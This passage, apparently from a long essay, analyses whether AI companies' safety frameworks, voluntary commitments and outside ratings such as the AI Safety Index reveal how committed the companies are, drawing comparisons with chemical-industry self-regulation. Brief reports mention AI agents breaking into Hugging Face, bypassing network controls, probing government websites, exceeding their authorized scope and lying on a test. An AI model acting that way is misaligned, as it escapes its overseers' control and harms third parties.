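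Google DeepMind had less to withdraw. SaferAI gave it no more than 25% on this criterion, compared with 50% for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, added a provision allowing the company to justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. The company also replaced the names of the three councils that had reviewed its decisions with "appropriate governance function", so a reader can no longer tell from the text who might stop a release. Not every change weakened the framework, which also gained sections on manipulation and misalignment.

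Meta clearly promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but it limited the promise to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The promise doesn't apply if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible. A company a few months behind the leaders could keep such a promise almost indefinitely without stopping development, because another company would usually have released a model with the dangerous ability first.

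The clearest retreat was by xAI, which is not one of the institute's four companies. In February 2025 it published a draft with specific capability thresholds and statements about what it "would" do. In the final version, published that August, it removed the thresholds and used "may" throughout. Its commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency became a statement that it "may notify" them. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes.

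### Why the companies say they changed

Anthropic has given the fullest explanation. The company's account combines three problems:

- The evidence about dangerous abilities was too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The safeguards needed for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build.

On the last point, it cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

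Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* presents the commercial side of the argument more plainly, quoting an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended relative thresholds in similar terms, arguing that a company with fixed thresholds could be at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

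By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observes that each attached heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the three offered to go first, and they left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. A less committed developer could endorse such a proposal and give up almost nothing, since the conditions are unlikely to be met soon.

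### Convergence, correction or both?

If the revisions were a move towards pooling, the companies' promises should have become more alike, and they have. In 2023, Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally set it apart. Now all four companies let competitors' behaviour affect their obligations, so the promise that should have been hardest for a less committed developer to copy no longer separates them.

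Promises of this kind can also lead developers to weaken their safeguards together. If three developers have safeguards at levels 6, 5 and 4, and each has promised to do at least as much as its most careless rival, the first two can drop to 4 without breaking their promises. If a newcomer arrives with safeguards at level 1, all three can drop to 1. Anthropic's appendix does include commitments to match rivals that do better, but the one most likely to apply, about adopting a single competitor's better safeguard, doesn't require a delay.

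There is also good evidence of honest correction, at least at Anthropic. The company says it considered keeping its pause commitment and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It announced the change openly and before reaching those levels. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was "rather negative", stress that Anthropic isn't lowering any existing safeguards. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a commitment officially now is more honest than breaking it silently later.

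A developer that cared only about its reputation would have had reason to wait, since it could keep getting credit for the promise until it came due. By withdrawing early, Anthropic gave up that credit and took the bad publicity. The withdrawal should therefore make readers think Anthropic is less likely to pause alone, but somewhat more likely to mean what the document still says.

Two facts count against the generous reading. First, California began enforcing published frameworks in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its riskiest promise in February. Fear of a fine could explain that as well as honesty could, although Anthropic already had a separate document for legal compliance, and it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Second, by its own account, Anthropic recognized even in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone,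 and it hoped that governments would be ready to help when the time came. Readers who gave Anthropic credit in 2023 for an unconditional promise were therefore crediting it for something it already doubted it could deliver without others.

Both explanations can be true. Anthropic may have corrected a promise that it couldn't keep, and the correction still moved it towards its competitors. The case for correction is weaker for Google DeepMind and weakest for xAI, which removed thresholds that its own model had passed. A reader who sees only the current documents can't tell these histories apart. The reasons a developer gives for a change, and when it gives them, may therefore reveal more about it than the new wording does.

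Anthropic also replaced part of what it withdrew with something closer to verifiable disclosure. Every three to six months, it now has to publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it considers that danger justified. For its most capable models, outside experts must review the report, and the company will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it won't restrict what they publish, except to protect confidential information. That comes close to the promise on which all twelve companies scored zero. When Anthropic introduced the outside review requirement in February 2026, it didn't yet apply to any of the company's models, but Anthropic said it was already running trials. A careless developer would find such a report harder to imitate than a pause commitment, because the developer would have to describe its present safeguards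 to people who can contradict it.

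## Whether joining a voluntary safety programme predicts conduct

Publishing a framework is informative about a developer only if developers that publish one later behave differently from those that don't. Once nearly all developers have published one, the frameworks can still be informative if developers with stronger ones behave better.

Members of a voluntary safety programme may behave better than outsiders even if the programme does nothing to improve their conduct. In Spence's example, education showed employers which workers were productive, although it taught those workers nothing. A programme could also make every member safer but attract the worst companies, so that members look no better than outsiders. A regulator deciding whether to support a programme needs to know its effect on conduct, but a recruit only needs to know whether members behave better, whatever the cause. Most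 studies of voluntary programmes estimate the effect, so their headline figures are often not the ones a recruit needs.

### How the White House signatories scored

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments cover more than severe risks. For example, companies promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find flaws), protect model weights, and mark AI-generated images and sound so people can recognize them.

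Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A zero means that they did not find sufficient evidence, so the company may have done nothing or may have acted without disclosing it.

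OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. (The paper contradicts itself about Palantir, which scores either 36.7% or 46.7%, but the lower figure would reduce the September average by only about one point.)

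By these scores, a reader who knew only that a company had signed should have expected it to score 69% when there were seven signatories and 53% once there were 16. But the study can't show whether signatories behave better than other companies, because it scored only signatories. It also can't show whether signing changed what companies did. For instance, all 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they would probably have advertised anyway.

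### Why the later signatories scored lower

One possible explanation for the gap is that some of the companies that joined in September did so mainly because their competitors had. We would expect such companies to do less to keep their commitments, as in partial pooling. The July commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best, so that companies well behind the frontier had something to promise.

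But several of the later signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for them. They may also publish less. These explanations predict score gaps in different parts of the study's table, which allows a rough check.

| Commitment | July 2023 signatories | September 2023 signatories | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% | 65 |
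| Sharing information on risks | 75% | 38% | 38 |
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% | 36 |
| Research on societal risks | 71% | 41% | 31 |
| Protecting model weights | 38% | 13% | 26 |
| Public reporting | 76% | 61% | 15 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% | 10 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 97% | 3 |

The gap between earlier and later signatories is largest on rewards for outsiders who find flaws, which a company can hardly offer in secret because nobody would respond. It is among the smallest on public reporting, where it should be large if the later signatories were merely more secretive. The gap therefore looks like a real difference in practice, although a company that sells software built on somebody else's model has less need to offer such rewards.

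Differences between the companies' businesses don't explain the whole gap between earlier and later signatories either. They lower the later signatories' scores for protecting model weights but raise their scores for marking AI-generated content, since companies without image or audio models got full marks for that by default. Without these two commitments, the gap widens from 24 points to 28. Company size explains even less, since Anthropic was far smaller than IBM, Nvidia or Salesforce and scored about 30 points higher than each.

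Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, separates the companies better than the date of signing does. Its six members average 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. Some of this gap is automatic, because membership itself largely earned them one of the 30 points. All six also signed in July 2023, so Inflection, the only other July signatory, is the only test of early signing without membership. It scored 36.7%, below the average of the September group, but it is a poor test case because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft by the time of the scoring.

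Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the first group's existing business practices better. If so, the date of signing predicts conduct mainly because it shows which companies were already at the frontier. The first three safety frameworks raise the same problem, because the companies that published them were also the first to need one.

### What Responsible Care predicted

Economists have much better data on the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public turned against chemical companies in general. In response, the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no pollution targets. Each company chose its own goals and assessed its own progress. One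 board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s it had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 companies, which ran 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. American law requires such facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release. They classed a facility as dirty if it released more than this.

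Dirtier companies were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known ones. Membership was therefore a weak sign of worse conduct. Its correlation with a company's emissions, relative to those of similar companies, was 0.08, and its correlation with the company's improvement over the following year was practically zero.

After adjusting for size, starting emissions and other differences, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. On a scale where companies' emissions had a standard deviation of 0.8, members fell behind by 0.045 a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with 2 points for members,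 perhaps because the programme drew attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox offer an explanation close to a pooling argument. Without a common code, companies respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, and outsiders can use those differences to tell which companies are serious. A common code makes the responses look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". They point out that the code also works as insurance, because a company that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice. This gives the companies that most need such insurance the most reason to join.

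The result could partly reflect who chose to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to learn from others, and would have improved slowly anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for this using conditions at a company's other plants. If strict local rules in New Jersey make it cheaper for a company to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than that of equivalent non-member plants, while the average plant was cutting its own by about 6% a year.

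### Does outside certification make membership more informative?

Until 2002, Responsible Care did not require anyone outside a company to check the company's claims. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has stronger checks. A facility has to review its environmental practices, adopt a plan and assign responsibilities. It can declare its own compliance, but the standard's sponsor strongly encourages an outside audit, and certified facilities undergo another every year. Setting up and auditing the system costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

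Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), compared 151 certified American facilities with 3,558 uncertified ones, all subject to air pollution law. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as breaking the rules. After adjusting for past compliance, inspections and the reasons facilities join, they estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

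The unadjusted difference is much smaller. According to the paper, certified facilities broke the rules 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The estimated effect is larger because facilities that had always complied, and so had little to gain, seldom joined. One plant manager told the researchers that the factory flew an ISO 14001 flag, but a neighbour who saw it could infer only the four-day difference. Even that difference is doubtful, because 96% of the facilities had no certificate, so the average for the whole sample should be close to 12.5%, yet the paper gives it as 11.4%. If the two figures were swapped by mistake, certified facilities broke the rules slightly more often.

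So ISO 14001 may have improved conduct noticeably while being almost useless as a signal. Prakash and Potoski later found in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average, so the benefit seems to extend beyond legal compliance.

Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005, which provides a test of whether outside audits improve members' conduct. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the requirement had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. An auditor who confirms that a company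 has a management system doesn't necessarily make its plants cleaner. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need impartial checks as well as pressure from regulators or campaigners.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

Responsible Care and safety frameworks both let a company choose its own targets and judge its own progress, and both can protect a company's reputation without changing what it does. These are the similarities that matter most for signaling. The evidence from the chemical industry is a good reason not to assume that members of a voluntary programme are more careful than average. It is a weaker guide to how AI developers compare with one another, because each writes its own framework instead of joining a common programme as chemical companies did, which leaves more room for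 differences between them.

There are also far fewer companies to compare in AI. King and Lenox could compare 130 members with well over 1,000 other companies, while only about twenty AI developers are close enough to the frontier for a comparison to make sense. Among the leading American developers, there are no outsiders left to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that concentrated industries tend to have few comparable outsiders because nearly all companies join a programme at the same time, and that this makes the programme's effects hard to identify.

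In that respect AI is closer to nuclear power, where a few operators have regulated themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations since the accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox describe this as a success, but one backed by the government. The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Regulation also limited competition between the operators. AI developers compete intensely, and the largest fine in California's law is $1 million, so they have more to gain than nuclear operators did from neglecting safety, and less reason to fear the government's response.

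### Developers that kept or missed their own terms

With so few companies, individual cases matter more. The plainest breach on record is probably xAI's. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's August 2025 framework dropped the capability thresholds in the earlier draft but set a limit on dishonesty: xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit didn't apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher objects that such a model arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control, because it acts more independently.

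OpenAI's case is more debatable. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level, and OpenAI admitted in its report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz, among others, thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

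In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told Gallagher's group that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. It then said it had carried out additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher concludes that Deep Think had apparently been running on this new model. If Google did carry out the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise, but readers can't tell whether it did.

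Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. A list of breaches doesn't show how often companies follow their policies, because nobody compiles the cases where a company ran a promised test and then released a model as planned.

At least one developer, OpenAI, appears to have kept its word when doing so meant pausing its own work. It has promised to halt development at the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards, and it began to apply this rule to Astra before it was sure the model would reach that level. On August 7, 2026, more than three weeks before it declared Astra Critical, OpenAI said it could not rule out that classification. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model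 Astra*.

The breaches also don't show that weaker frameworks go with worse conduct. xAI's breach is easy to see because the limit it missed was a number. A developer that had promised only to consider a model's honesty could have released the same model without breaking that promise. Counting breaches therefore favours vague frameworks, just as counting revisions does.

Strict terms can distort a developer's conduct without causing a breach. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But a reader who saw only a clean record could not tell whether a developer had tested carefully or had given in to such pressure.

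### What the pauses of 2026 say about type

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers paused work in the way that pause commitments describe. In August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

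OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These were costly acts, the kind readers should look for under signaling theory, but nearly all of them followed incidents. OpenAI's August pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the September pause to an agent that bypassed network controls to consult an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press links it to agents that probed US government websites. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

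A less committed developer would also have had good reason to pause after such incidents. It would expect lawsuits, official inquiries and nervous customers, and it might not know how to prevent the next incident. The worked example starts with a 40% probability that a developer is committed. If 95% of committed developers and 75% of the others would pause after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, seeing a pause raises that probability only to 46%. If 30% of committed developers and 5% of the others would pause without an incident, an unprompted pause would raise it to 80%.

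The incident is also evidence about whether OpenAI was committed. If 30% of committed developers and 50% of the others would have such an incident in a given year, the incident and the pause together leave the probability that OpenAI was committed at 34%, lower than before either happened. These figures are invented, but the pauses could easily be good news about what OpenAI is doing without being evidence that it was committed all along. A pause in 2026 may reflect what OpenAI's management learned from the Hugging Face incident rather than what it thought when it published its framework in 2023.

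OpenAI's shelved release is somewhat better evidence, because a company that wanted to avoid finding a problem could have tested less or interpreted the results more generously. Still, few customers want a model that goes beyond its instructions, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Immediate commercial interest is a less likely explanation for Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model by at least six weeks, but that decision too came after the company's own incidents.

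### Why no good correlation exists yet

The direct way to test framework strength as a signal would be to score each developer's framework and conduct, then check whether the scores correlate. Eight companies have both a framework score from SaferAI and a White House score. The correlation between the two is about 0.85, which seems to strongly support reading frameworks closely.

However, both scores measure mostly what companies publish. Wang and colleagues used safety frameworks among their sources, so a company that writes thorough documents will tend to do well on both, whatever its staff do. Even if the White House scores measured conduct perfectly, with only eight companies the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97 by the usual calculation.

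Outsiders also can't see much of the conduct that matters, such as how often a developer's leadership has overruled its safety staff or how many launches the developer has quietly delayed. Eleven of the 16 White House signatories showed no evidence of protecting model weights, according to the study's abstract, but some of them may have excellent security and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

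Incident counts may not be a better measure, even though incidents are harder to hide, because the public record depends on what each developer detects and discloses. Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a year, detects eight and publishes all eight, while another has twenty, detects ten and publishes two. The public record would then show four times as many incidents for the safer developer. Anthropic's three breaches are public because the company disclosed them. King and Lenox were similarly concerned that chemical companies in Responsible Care may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

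The researchers could rely on a law that had required every large plant to report the same chemicals since 1987, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable reporting law yet, and New York's upcoming requirement to report serious incidents will cover only a few large developers.

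## How outside ratings try to tell developers apart

A recruit could spend days working out which of two safety frameworks is stronger and still not know how either company behaves. An outside rating, a score or grade from a body the developer doesn't control, could save her the work. Suppose that 40 of every 100 developers are committed, as in the worked example, and that a rater passes 80% of them and 30% of the less committed ones. Then 50 developers pass, of which 32 are committed, and 50 fail, of which 8 are committed. A pass raises the probability that a developer is committed from 40% to 64%, and a fail lowers it to 16%.

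But less committed developers can study what the rater rewards and write their documents to match. As more of them pass, the recruit learns less from a pass or a fail.

| Share of less committed developers that pass | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% | 16% |
| 50% | 52% | 21% |
| 70% | 43% | 31% |
| 80% | 40% | 40% |

In the worked example, a developer's reward is 10 times the probability readers assign to its being committed, so at first a pass earns 6.4 and a fail 1.6. A less committed developer that raises its chance of passing from 30% to 70% gains 0.4 × (6.4 − 1.6), or about 1.9. The gain shrinks as others do the same and readers discount a pass. If learning the rater's criteria reduces a developer's reward by 1, about two thirds of less committed developers learn them, and a pass then raises the probability only to about 49%. The result is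 again partial pooling, but developers now imitate a good rating instead of a framework.

A rater could keep its criteria secret to prevent this, but then nobody could check its grades, and honest companies couldn't use them to improve. It would do better to grade things that an imitator can't easily produce.

### Early attempts to grade frameworks

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a way to grade frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), when only four companies had published one. Their rubric has seven criteria for answering three questions.

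| Question | Criteria | Examples of what graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness | Evidence that the safeguards work, safety margins |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Enough money and staff, incentives to comply, protection from interference by the product team |
| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny | Clear wording, audits of how the company applies the framework |

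The rubric divides the criteria into 21 indicators. Graders give each criterion a letter from A, for a framework with almost no room for improvement, to F, for one where almost every part needs work. They can answer a survey separately, or take part in a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. Alaga and colleagues warn that these experts may be swayed by the most prominent participant instead of the best argument. A third option is an audit with access to confidential information.

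The three criteria about whether a developer will follow its framework bear most directly on its type, but they are also hard to grade from outside. A framework can name the person responsible for it, but outsiders can't tell from the text whether managers reward her for delaying a launch. Alaga and colleagues say that audits are particularly useful for these three criteria and for credibility. Outsiders with only the text can grade transparency with some confidence, but an imitator can also produce a clearly written framework.

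The feasibility criterion is also in tension with signaling theory. A framework scores well on it if the company can easily meet its commitments, but a commitment separates developers only if an imitator would find it hard to meet. Alaga and colleagues designed the rubric for a different purpose, which is to judge whether a framework will control risks, and a framework can't do that if nobody can keep its commitments.

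They advise against a single overall grade. Suppose a framework gets an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for every other criterion. If an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, the framework averages 2.9, close to a B, even though following it perfectly wouldn't keep anyone safe. They suggest multiplying the scores for the three questions instead, which would give this framework a zero.

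AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, graded what companies were doing to prevent catastrophic risks, not just what their frameworks promised. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025. It is now used mainly as a source for the institute's index, which draws on the site's record of companies' technical safety research and adds newer work and companies the site didn't cover.

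### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index is the most prominent current rating. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in November 2024, covering six companies, and the fourth in July 2026, covering nine. This Summer 2026 edition seems to be the latest, since the institute's home page still presented it as the index at the start of December.

The institute chose companies with highly capable models, mostly from a public leaderboard, and made sure to include North America, Europe and Asia. It grades them on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). The grading took four steps:

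1. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies.
2. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance received the evidence. They graded the domains that matched their expertise, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator.
3. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain.
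4. It averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Developer | Published framework by June 2026 | Answered survey | Safety frameworks | Overall grade | Overall score | Previous overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ | 1.32 | D |
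| Z.ai | No | Yes | D- | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | No | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | No | No | F | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The institute seems to round each score down to the next grade, since OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. (The report's text does give OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C.)

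Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. Anthropic's B- for its framework contributes about 0.45 to 0.5 of its 2.66 points. With a zero in that domain, Anthropic would have scored about 2.2 and still have ranked second. For a recruit who wants to know how strong a company's framework is, the domain grade is a better guide than the overall grade, which mostly measures other things.

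The grades also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek got its F for frameworks before it published its policy in December 2026, and OpenAI got its C for current harms before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

### Why xAI barely beat two companies without a framework

xAI had published a framework and got a D in that domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published none and got a D-. If the institute rounds down, a D means a score from 1.0 to just under 1.3, and a D- means one from 0.7 to just under 1.0. xAI's lead is therefore less than 0.6 points in this domain and less than 0.1 overall, and both other companies ranked above it overall.

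The reviewers gave xAI credit for some useful work on how its models could cause harm and for some of its thresholds. But the framework names no one with the authority to act on those thresholds and no group to advise, audit or oversee the company, so the reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. Z.ai told the institute that its team has at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around safeguards.

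This is evidence that the index can help break a pool. When an audience rewards every document equally, developers have no reason to write more than the minimum. The index's reviewers gave almost no credit for a document that no one was in charge of, but they gave much higher grades for fuller frameworks, and no company without a framework got more than a D-.

The reviewers graded xAI mainly on what it had written, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on the little they could find in place of a framework. The grades therefore don't show that the three companies manage severe risks about equally well. The reviewers had so few facts about each company that one who cared more about safety teams than documents could have reversed the order.

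The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". If so, the ratings are poor evidence of a company's type, because a company that does what the law requires might not do it voluntarily. But regulation can't explain why DeepSeek got an F for frameworks when the other two, under the same national rules, each got a D-. The institute's summary for frameworks lists no binding Chinese rule that applies to the three companies, only a voluntary standard for risk management.

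The remark fits current harms better, since Chinese law requires security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got their best grade in that domain, a C-, but DeepSeek got only a D-.

The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American habits. It says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep the voluntary promises common in the United States or to follow the draft laws and government standards common in China, and it left that judgment to the reviewers.

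### Does the index reward safety or disclosure?

The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it assumes that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also admits that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just publishes little. For example, it didn't try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

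Companies that disclose little are hard to grade on governance. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower there. Z.ai got an F, although some reviewers noted that it had no reported incidents. Others found too little to evaluate. Z.ai's grade mainly reflects how little outsiders know about its treatment of whistleblowers.

The index grades information sharing as a separate domain, so disclosure also counts directly. If two companies behaved identically but one got a B+ in this domain and the other got a D, their overall scores would differ by 0.38, which is exactly Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. But leaving out the domain would not change the ranking, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places. So Anthropic doesn't rank first just because it publishes a lot, although doing so also gives reviewers more to reward in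 the other domains.

The Future of Life Institute also publishes recommendations for how each company can raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". These can help a committed developer that has overlooked something. But if the effort really is modest, a less committed developer can make it too, so readers should give less weight to the improved grade.

A developer that writes its documents to fit the rubric should do better in the domains that depend most on documents, and xAI's grades roughly fit this pattern. It got a D in both safety frameworks and information sharing, a D- in risk assessment, where the institute looks at tests that companies have run, and an F in the other three domains. But xAI is only one company, and its low grades have other explanations. In the current harms domain, for example, reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual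 images of real people, including minors.

Reviewers sometimes looked past the documents. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable scores for quality. But the company also enforces an agreement that stops a former insider from criticizing it, which a recruit wouldn't learn from the policy alone, and the reviewers lowered the grade for that reason.

### The companies that didn't answer

Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and they have the four lowest overall scores. The five companies that answered average 1.83 and the other four average 0.58.

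Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions about safety. But not answering lowers a company's grade, since one of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether it took part in the survey. Companies that answer can also fill gaps in the public record. Google DeepMind, for example, shared its internal whistleblowing policy through the survey, so the reviewers could grade it.

xAI had answered for earlier editions and stopped in 2026, when its overall grade fell from D to F. Under the logic of unraveling, readers should assume that a company that stops answering has something to hide. But the people who used to fill in the survey may simply have left. The index can't show how much of xAI's fall comes from worse conduct and how much from missing answers.

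### How much depends on the reviewers?

The reviewers choose their own weights, so they can agree on every fact and still give different grades. Suppose a framework deserves 3 points for identifying risks, 2 for analysing them, 2 for its safeguards and 0 for governance. A reviewer who weights the four equally gives it 1.75, or a C-. A reviewer who thinks governance matters as much as the other three together gives it 1.17, or a D.

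Averaging reduces the effect of such differences. If each reviewer's judgment is typically off by half a grade point, and four reviewers grade each domain, the average is off by about 0.25 in a domain and 0.1 overall. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would then be fairly secure, but Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud would be well within the error. All the reviewers read the same evidence, so averaging can't remove a mistake or a gap in it. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

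The reviewers' treatment of military work shows another problem with discretion. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence contracts. Yet according to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which they criticized for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that Anthropic also tops the index. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that a human had made the final decision. Either the reviewers criticized Anthropic for the best-known case and overlooked similar work at other companies, or they found the other companies' work less serious and didn't explain why.

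Changes between editions make trends harder to read. For 2026, the institute kept 35 indicators and added two to current harms, on serious incidents and military use. It also added a reviewer and asked companies more about their ties to outside evaluators. xAI's overall score fell by at least 0.35. The two new indicators could explain the whole fall only if xAI's current-harms grade had dropped by at least 2.1 points, which would require an earlier grade of C or better. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below a C+, so it could have fallen by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.4 points.

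### Two ratings from the same evidence

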